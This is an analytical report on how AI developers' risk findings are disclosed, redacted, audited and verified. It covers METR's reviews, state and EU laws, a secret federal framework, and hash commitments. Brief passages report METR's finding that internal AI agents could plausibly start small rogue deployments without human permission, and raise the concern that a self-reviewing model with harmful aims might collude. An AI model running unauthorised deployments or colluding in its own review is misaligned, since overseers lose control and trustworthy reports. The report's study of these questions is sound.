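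The answer options were a more serious problem than the missing answer. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%. If all 15 had thought there was a 40% chance, Anthropic could have published the same sentence, even though a 40% chance would hardly justify calling the risk very low.

METR also found that the wording might have pushed people towards reassuring answers. The survey's title named ASL-4, the safety level the survey was meant to help rule in or out, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it received only summaries of those conversations.

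Outsiders could have found some of these weaknesses, because the sample size was public and the system card gave the five original answers. But outsiders could not have known about the missing answer, the 50% option or the wording of the table. These details would not help anyone build a weapon and would be of little use to a competitor. Anthropic could have published the questionnaire and a count of the answers without naming any employee.

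METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. But METR had also run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated an important field of research, so METR accepted that the risk was very low. A reviewer who assesses a model before release has no record of public use to rely on.

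METR again published two versions of its review, one about the report as it stood and one written on the assumption that Anthropic would make the corrections it had promised. The original review lists the miscounted answer among its main findings. In the updated review, METR says in the summary that it had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and explains the miscount in a footnote and an appendix. METR recommends the original, but someone who opened only the updated review could easily miss the error.

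### Four companies in one review

In the same month, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR investigated whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down.

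Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and a wide range of unpublished information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which unpublished facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. METR considered this an improvement on earlier agreements that required it to submit certain reports for approval.

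The companies still had considerable influence because they could redact or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that this was a subjective decision, and that the companies removed some interesting details supporting its main claims, with no note in the text. Readers cannot see where these unmarked redactions are, so they have to trust METR's judgment of what was relevant enough to mention.

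Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could also leave the project without METR telling anyone. Readers can see that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth joined and left after METR found something embarrassing. The option to leave quietly presumably also made it harder for METR to press a company that was still taking part.

METR acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the project's design and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which is understandable in a pilot, but customers and regulators often want those comparisons.

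### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second full risk report in mid-August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's cybersecurity content, notes that the report is 186 pages long and that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi was grateful for the amount of new and sometimes alarming information, but his favourable view depended on the presumption that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it". A reviewer with the private version can partly test that presumption.

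Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) could not test this report very far in METR's first review of it, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publishing in October. Reviewers working this way can judge whether the argument holds together with the withheld passages included, but they can provide little assurance that the data behind it are right, which METR had tried to check in the pilot through questions and an employee interview.

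METR had far more access for its next review, published on November 5. It saw the private version of the August report and other internal data, and interviewed employees over about 11 weeks. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

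METR also compared the public report with what it had seen privately and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is the clearest example so far of a reviewer using withheld material to correct the impression that a developer's public report gives. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration, so readers learned that the report understated it but not the full extent.

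A separate METR study published the same day estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. The materiality test had a very different result here than in March. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as writing that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk". thezvi also reports that METR's uncertainty ran from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, a range wide enough to give readers good reason to want the evidence as well as the central estimate.

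Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for speeding up their own research, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

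The second reason, that publishing the material could be dangerous, is legitimate but hard to separate from the first. A method that makes AI research much faster is valuable to a competitor for the same reason that it might be dangerous. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, so it had a strong commercial interest in protecting both its secrets and its reputation. METR could help by estimating how much of the redacted material would have been withheld on safety grounds alone. Readers would then know whether evidence was missing because publishing it would endanger everyone or because it would hurt Anthropic's business.

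Anthropic also had one of its own models review the August report. A model can read a long document quickly, and the company can show it secrets without sending them to an outsider. But Anthropic trains the model, writes its instructions and decides what it sees, so the review is not independent. Part of the report is also about whether Anthropic's models have harmful aims, and a model that did have them would have a reason to approve a reassuring report. In March, METR had recommended using several different language models for the automated scans of training environments and having people verify their judgements, since a single system might miss a problem or collude.

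The table compares METR's reviews.

| Published | What METR saw | Redactions or omissions | The companies' power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full report, internal review, private answers, one interview | Small and all marked; two items material | Review under a confidentiality agreement; no changes made |
| March 2026 | Full report and private answers | Five, all marked; no large influence | Redaction and a general veto |
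| May 2026, research automation | Supplementary document and private answers | No redactions to assess; substantial unpublished evidence | Redaction and a general veto |
| May 2026, four companies | Internal models and company information | Noted only if highly relevant to the conclusions | Approval of unpublished facts but not of the report |
| October 2026 | Internal version of the August report | No redactions to METR's review | Redaction and a general veto |
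| November 2026 | Private report, internal data, interviews | Some of the most important evidence redacted | Redaction of any unpublished information |

Access rose and fell over this period, and reviewers had less of it in the October 2026 review than in the pilot a year earlier. More access did not always leave the public better informed. METR saw the most material in November 2026, when it could publish the smallest share of the evidence that mattered to its conclusions.

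### Secrecy agreements and vetoes

A reviewer usually signs a nondisclosure agreement before seeing anything, and the developer then reads the review before publication to check that it reveals no secrets. In the pilot, METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would look only for confidential information and not try to approve the conclusions. In March 2026, METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. METR said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

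A veto is more worrying than a redaction, even if the developer never uses it. A reviewer who knows that the whole document could disappear may soften its criticism in advance, and readers would see no sign of this. The March and May reviews had one safeguard. Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the reports, so outsiders could have asked why if a review had not appeared. Companies in the four-company project could leave in secret, so outsiders could not have learned anything from a company's absence.

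METR has had similar arrangements with OpenAI. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5: details of a list of assumptions it had asked OpenAI to confirm, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a document not meant as robust formal oversight. A developer gives up almost nothing by allowing such a list, and it helps readers more than a general assurance because they can judge whether the missing categories sound important.

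Anthropic loosened its terms in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

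That is much narrower than Anthropic's right in the November review to redact any unpublished information. McCandlish said the November work had begun earlier and was separate from the new arrangement. It is therefore too early to say whether the narrower rules would have let METR publish the evidence Anthropic removed. The answer may depend on how broadly Anthropic reads "model architecture".

### The independence of the reviewer

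The terms of publication are not the only objection to METR's role. In September 2026, before Anthropic announced the new terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be one, because it was too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it had. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

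METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, which removes one common source of bias. But METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them, which it relies on in its own research. A reviewer that offended a company could lose the access its work depends on.

METR's record is evidence against the strongest version of this criticism. METR publicly said that Anthropic's survey could not support the company's conclusion, and later that Anthropic's public report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. A reviewer that merely wanted to please Anthropic would not have published either finding. But outsiders can see only the criticisms METR published, and METR has said it left some unflattering claims out of its four-company report.

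The developer also chooses the reviewer. Anthropic invited METR in for the November study, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that such access still depends on company policy. A developer could choose the most sympathetic of several qualified organisations, and honest reviews by that organisation would still give a flattering picture overall. Letting someone else assign the reviewer would solve this, but it would require an authority that developers accept or a law that compels them to accept one.

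Secrets shown to a reviewer can also leak from the reviewer. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

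The same kind of mistake could do much more harm if a reviewer held the details of a dangerous biological finding. Letting the reviewer read the material on the developer's premises and hardware, as METR's six employees can, would reduce this danger but make the reviewer more dependent on the developer.

### Biology, outside testers and levels of audit

METR's reviews provide almost no assurance about the findings for which secrecy is most justified. In its May 2026 review, METR said that it lacked expertise in fields such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February report, though readers who heard that METR had reviewed the report might wrongly assume that it had. METR also could not examine in depth Anthropic's assumption that AI would automate AI research before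 it automated other dangerous research.

Other outsiders have filled part of this gap. One group reviewed Anthropic's biological and chemical rating for Mythos 5.1, and SecureBio has tested several OpenAI models before release. Unlike METR in its reviews, SecureBio produces its own evidence. It writes the questions, runs the model and publishes a report with its own redactions, so readers do not have to trust the developer's scores.

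However, an outside tester usually cannot see everything the developer based its decision on. SecureBio's scores do not show whether OpenAI had more worrying results from other tests. METR's reviewers can ask about those results, but they often have to accept the developer's account of them. To check a rating properly, an outsider would need to run its own tests on the model and read the evidence that the developer left out.

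*Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 proposal from the nonprofit AVERI, defines four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much assurance an outside review provides. They range from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors. AVERI recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier companies and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

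METR's reviews of single sections probably belong near the bottom of this scale, because they had limited time and relied heavily on material Anthropic chose to provide. METR's employee-level access is closer to continuous verification, although six people who work at Anthropic's discretion cannot rule out deliberate deception. If developers had to state the level of each review, readers would be less likely to confuse a light reading of an internal document with an 11-week investigation.

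Even a perfectly independent auditor needs a standard. An accountant can check a company's books against detailed rules, but no comparable rules exist for deciding whether an AI model might escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues for this reason that talk of verifying and auditing AI companies is premature. She writes that companies rarely make claims precise enough for anyone to verify cleanly, and that researchers have no settled way of measuring whether a model would try to undermine its developers. A reviewer therefore mostly contributes its own judgement, and if the evidence stays secret, other researchers cannot find the reviewer's mistakes or develop better standards.

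Her argument applies strongly to the November study, where the experts were unsure how fast AI was accelerating research. It applies less to a biological test in which a trusted specialist only has to confirm that an answer is correct and dangerous. Publishing that answer could cause harm, and other scientists would learn little about AI from it. Developers therefore have a better case for relying on a few reviewers in biology than in studies of the pace of research. So far, they have given METR its deepest access for studying the pace of research.

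## What laws and governments require to be disclosed

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic invited it. Laws in California, New York and Illinois and a code of practice in the European Union now leave developers less discretion, by setting a minimum they must publish and limiting their reasons for withholding the rest. The EU and Illinois also have someone outside the company read the full version.

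### Three state laws with one redaction rule

California acted first, with SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its stricter duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025).

A large developer must publish a framework that describes its capability thresholds and how it assesses catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include these summaries in a system card. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because the model gave expert-level help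 with a biological weapon.

The developer may redact what it publishes where this is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and keep the unredacted text for five years. A bare label such as "[Appendix redacted]", which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, would satisfy this rule only if naming the redacted subject would itself do harm.

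The word "summaries" leaves a larger gap. A developer that blacks out a sentence has to explain why, but one that leaves the sentence out of its summary has arguably redacted nothing. The law therefore gives developers some reason to omit information rather than redact it. METR's work on Anthropic's staff survey showed how much a summary can hide without any redactions.

SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A true summary that left out an alarming result could break this rule. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers.

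The attorney general would first have to learn about the omission, and the developer does not have to send the state an unredacted copy. An employee could reveal the omission, and the law protects staff who work on critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority.

California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so if a company found a dangerous ability in a model it used but never released, the state might receive a summary without the public being told.

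New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill amending it (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats California's redaction clause almost word for word. It also raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. The office can consider requiring developers to publish more. For example, it could make them list the tests whose results they left out of their summaries.

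Neither state has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework, according to the law firm Akerman. Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds one. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year and show the auditor unredacted versions of everything the Act requires the developer to publish. The Act lets the developer restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises.

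The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains both the redaction rule and the ban on misleading statements, so its job should include checking whether each redaction was necessary. Its report must say whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The auditor does not have to judge how dangerous the model is. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. However, the developer still chooses the auditor and can look for a sympathetic one.

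State officials see less than the auditor does. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report and send the state the same copy. Officials who ask for access are entitled only to a redacted version. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one occasionally, perhaps during an investigation.

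### A full report for the regulator in Europe

The EU separates what its regulator sees from what the public sees. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is voluntary and helps providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it must give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a full Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The company may redact only what national security laws require it to redact. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim report without delay.

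The AI Office can also request a detailed description of the company's evaluations and their results. According to the Code's glossary, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company can show that its results are reproducible by, for example, securely giving the AI Office its test data, code and elicitation techniques. Outside readers almost never get enough information to repeat a private test.

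Under the Code, the public is entitled to much less than officials are. A company must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and it can describe the results at a high level. It may remove material to keep its safeguards effective or to protect "sensitive commercial information", a broader category than trade secrets. The Code does not require the company to mark or explain what it removed. European officials can therefore learn more than American officials, even though the public in Europe may learn less than the public in California.

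The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among these powers. The Code sets no fines, but Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving misleading information in answer to a formal request. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

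| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Frameworks and audits from 2028 | AI Act duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| What a large developer must publish | Framework, and summaries of risk assessments and results | Same as California | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report and a summary of it | Summaries of its framework and Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
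| Grounds for withholding | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same as California | Same as California | Effectiveness of safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
| Duty to explain redactions | Yes, as far as the reason for the redaction allows | Same as California | Same as California | None in the public summary |
| Who receives the full version | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years | Same as California | The auditor | The AI Office, except where national security law forbids it |
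| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act, for misleading answers to formal requests |

### One finding under four regimes

Suppose a large American developer tests a new model shortly before releasing it in 2028. On 50 unpublished questions about laboratory work with viruses, the model scores 80% and experts average 40%. In a separate exercise, the model produces an idea for a weapon that the reviewers consider plausible and new. Two of the five reviewers think the model has crossed the developer's highest threshold, but the developer's managers decide it has not. The developer wants to withhold the questions, the idea, the method used to elicit the model's capabilities, and the reviewers' disagreement.

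In California, the developer must publish a summary of the assessment and its result. It could describe the test in general terms, give both scores and state that the model is below the threshold. If it included the other material in its report, it could redact the questions and the idea to protect public safety, and perhaps the elicitation method as a trade secret. None of the permitted grounds for redaction covers the disagreement. But the developer could leave the disagreement out of the summary without marking a gap, and would risk a penalty only if the omission made the summary materially misleading. It might argue that managers are entitled to overrule two reviewers.

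The result would be the same in New York, unless its new office had by then made rules requiring developers to report such disagreements. A developer that had already broken the law would also face a larger fine.

In Illinois, the auditor could read the unredacted report and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit, so it would have a good chance of finding the reviewers' dissent. It could then say in its own report that the public summary was misleading. But the audit is annual, so customers might have been using the model for months by then. The developer could also redact the auditor's report before publishing it, on the same grounds it can use to redact its own.

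The EU's AI Office would receive the full report by the release date, or within 15 business days of it. The developer has to explain in the report why the risks are acceptable, and officials could ask for the detailed results to check that explanation. The public summary might mention only that the model did well in biology and that the developer had strengthened its filters. If the US government classified the weapon idea, US law could also prevent the developer from showing it to the AI Office, and the Code would allow the developer to redact it.

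In all three state laws, the term "critical safety incident" mostly covers actual harm, so the finding would not count as one. The faster deadlines for reporting such incidents, 72 hours in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California, would therefore not apply.

### What government testers publish

Governments also test models themselves. In May 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute reported how five models performed on private chemistry and biology questions, without naming the models. That November, it and its American counterpart published a joint report that named the model tested, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave scores on biological and cyber tests. The institute does not publish its private questions or the answers to them.

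Developers publish some of the institute's other findings in their system cards, as Anthropic did with the institute's result on Mythos 5 and safety research. The developer decides how prominently to present each finding, and Simula thought Anthropic had played this one down. The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it has a reason to keep developers willing to cooperate, much as METR does.

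In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a detailed, unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation and had no company secrets to protect.

The US government has been less open about American companies. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for security tests before release. A week later, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. The link first led to an error message and then to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why.

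### The confidential White House framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on cybersecurity threats from frontier models. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the order calls for a classified process by which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. It also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to those models up to 30 days before release.

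The administration finished the framework by the start of August and presented it to a group of technology companies, which agreed to it. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. The public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered, what thresholds it used, or which "trusted partners" would get early access to the most powerful models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later voluntarily disclosed that the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive", as CBS News reported.

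On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed requests with four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records, subject to nine exemptions. It asked for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority, and wanted a quick answer. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the value of the records "is measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the secret review. Congress also had to decide by September 30 whether to renew legal protections that the government said it needed for GOLD EAGLE, a related information clearinghouse.

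When Protect Democracy went to court at the start of September, two of the agencies had not acknowledged the request. By the middle of the month, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found them almost entirely redacted. The pages confirmed that two senior officials had taken part in the discussions but disclosed almost nothing about the framework.

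More than two dozen organisations from the left and right then asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. Protect Democracy narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government in September. But on October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director told it that all 30 documents found, totalling 60 pages, were exempt from disclosure. The government said it could not release any part of them.

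The letter came with an index describing each withheld record, as FOIA lawsuits usually require. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) identified from the index a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The public therefore knows the framework's title, date and length, but none of its terms.

The government cited three exemptions to withhold the framework: Exemption 1 for classified information, Exemption 3 for information that another law protects, and Exemption 5 for privileged material such as internal deliberations and legal advice. It did not cite Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets, so protecting the companies is not among its stated reasons. Exemption 5 may be hard to defend for a finished document, because US courts have held since the 1970s that it does not let agencies withhold their "working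 law", the rules they apply. The government could reply that a voluntary framework is not law.

### Secret tests and secret rules

Governments have advantages over private testers as confidential reviewers. They employ weapons specialists who can compare a model's answer with classified knowledge. Officials with security clearances can go to prison for leaking, and government laboratories have long experience of storing dangerous information. METR, a private tester, accidentally exposed a connection to its internal systems in 2026. A government tester is probably the best available reviewer for the hazardous details of a biological finding.

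A government can also, in theory, compel a developer to cooperate, though this argument supports the EU's system much better than the American one. The Commission can demand information and access to models, while the White House framework is voluntary and the three state laws do not routinely give officials an unredacted report. A developer could decline the federal review, and outsiders might never find out.

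The main objection to secret reviews is that the public cannot tell whether they are competent or fair. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" as well as avoidable mistakes. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that limited how it could use their technology. Protect Democracy is a party to the lawsuit, so this is an advocate's account. Even if the accusation is wrong, secrecy is still a concern because officials could treat a favoured company leniently without anyone noticing.

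The reviewers may also have interests of their own. The NSA helps fix software flaws but also exploits them for espionage, so it might value a model's hacking ability for reasons that have little to do with whether the model is safe to release.

There are strong reasons to keep the contents of a test secret, but only weak ones to keep most of the rules around it secret. Whether to publish an exact threshold is a harder question, because a developer who knew it could aim to finish just below it. But the large companies that agreed to the framework have the most to gain from gaming it, and they presumably know more about its terms than the public does. Smaller developers that might want to know whether a future model will be covered have to guess.

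Publishing the framework's legal authority, its terms of participation and the names of the companies that have taken part would not help anyone build a weapon or attack a computer. Publishing the list of trusted partners could be riskier, since attackers might target organisations with early access to powerful models. The government could instead publish the criteria for becoming a partner and withhold the names.

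In a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) case, a judge may read the withheld records in private and order the government to release any part that no exemption covers. The judge can decide whether the secrecy is lawful but is not equipped to assess the quality of the tests. Testers from an allied government could help with that. If the UK and US institutes each tested the same model and published only their ratings, readers could see whether the ratings differed without either institute revealing its test questions.

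## Proving a finding without publishing it

Judges, auditors and government testers can check a withheld finding, but everyone else has to trust them. Cryptography can replace some of that trust. A developer can publish evidence about a secret text or calculation, and anyone can check the evidence without learning the secret.

### Sealing a text with a hash

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. To commit to a finding, a developer takes these steps:

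1. It writes the finding down and generates a long random string.
2. It joins the string to the text, computes the hash of the two together, and publishes only the hash.
3. Later, it publishes the text and the string. Anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches.

The hash hides the text because the only known practical way to recover the text is by guessing. Without the random string, a short text would be easy to guess. If the finding were a whole-number score from 0% to 100%, an outsider could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. With a random string of 256 binary digits, the outsider would also have to guess which of 2²⁵⁶ strings was used, which is far beyond any computer.

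The hash commits the developer to the original text because the developer cannot find a second text with the same hash. For a 224-bit hash, finding two matching texts would take about 2¹¹² attempts, or roughly 5 followed by 33 zeros.

Opening a commitment shows that the developer had the text by the day readers first saw the hash, but not that the text is true or that the developer found nothing else. A developer could also write in one text that its model is below a threshold and in another that it is above, commit to both, and later reveal whichever suits it. This is harder if the developer has to list all its commitments in one place and open every one, because readers can ask about any that stay closed.

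Commitments can be useful even for a text that is too dangerous ever to publish. If a developer published a hash of each unredacted report that California requires it to keep, an investigator could later confirm that their copy matched the original. A government could commit to a secret threshold in the same way, so that it could not change it unnoticed after seeing a favoured company's score.

### Anthropic's hashes for unpatched flaws

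On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) said that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. They recognised that this made their claims hard to verify, and published hashes of seven reports on flaws and eight demonstrations of attacks. They promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. They acknowledged in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty".

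A mid-July copy of the post still contained all 15 hashes. Anthropic was not necessarily late, because the deadline had not passed for any flaw it had reported after early March.

Anthropic has since extended the method to a much larger set of findings. In May it opened a public ledger of flaws that its models had found in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse. On November 2 the ledger listed 7,349 hashes, one for each finding Anthropic had reported or planned to report (Anthropic, 2026). At first an entry shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds severity ratings once it has told the software's maintainers, and names the project and the type of flaw only when the period for private repair ends. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, pointed out that "disclosed" in Anthropic's figures means reported to maintainers, not made public.

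According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a reader can check a revealed entry by downloading the underlying document, computing its hash and comparing it with the one in the ledger. The document includes the project, the location of the flaw, a description and the steps to reproduce it. The listed contents don't include a random string. Omitting one is probably harmless here, because nobody could guess a long technical description word for word, but it would be a serious mistake for a short text such as a test score, which could be guessed.

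The dates in the ledger are less reliable than the hashes. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and says it can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A reader who wants proof of the date therefore needs an independent copy of the ledger from that time. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 revealed flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If Anthropic had published a hash for each flaw as soon as it was found, readers could tell whether the discovery came before the patch.

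The ledger also offers some protection against selective revealing, because Anthropic never removes a hash. But Anthropic can withdraw an entry before revealing it, and readers then see only the hash and the date. They cannot tell whether the finding was wrong, someone already knew of the flaw, or an edit to the document gave it a new hash. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

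A hash also can't force a developer to reveal the finding behind it. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found ten entries in June that were past Anthropic's 90-day deadline but still undisclosed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reported that in November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that had passed the deadline. Delaying disclosure is a reasonable way to protect users of unpatched software, but it means the developer decides when outsiders can check its claims. Anthropic will cut the deadline to 30 days for serious flaws it reports from January 2027 onward, partly because other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws.

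Anthropic does not say how many entries it has revealed. Garrity counted 217 that Anthropic had marked as fixed by November 2, about 3% of the ledger. Anthropic's own count of patched flaws was 629. The difference may be partly because Anthropic withholds the details for some weeks after a patch comes out.

### What outsiders confirmed

The revealed hashes can show that Anthropic had these reports, but other people had to work out whether the reports were right.

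| Who checked | What they checked | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security firms working with Anthropic | 6,376 findings | 6,009 real (94.2%) | Anthropic |
| Maintainers | 5,087 reported findings | 3,635 acknowledged, 629 patched | Anthropic |
| Maintainers who gave a severity rating, up to September | Findings that Claude had also rated | 51.3% high or critical, against 91.5% according to Claude | Garrity |
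| The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool | 34 reports | 19 not vulnerabilities, 6 confirmed as low severity | Infosecurity Magazine |

The 94.2% figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. The firms also probably did not review a random sample. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) relays a warning from the security company Echo that an earlier, similar figure may have described only the best candidates. By November, outside firms had reviewed about one in six of the 37,966 candidates that Anthropic's models had produced.

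Curl's maintainer had a much worse experience. Anthropic now sends many reports without outside review to maintainers who ask for them, and these are presumably less accurate. Curl may also be unrepresentative, especially since many people have already searched its code for flaws. wolfSSL, which makes a cryptography library, published an account of how Mythos Preview helped harden its software. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-P23DVQM2 · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), a revealed ledger entry about that library, records that Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer all rated the flaw's severity as high.

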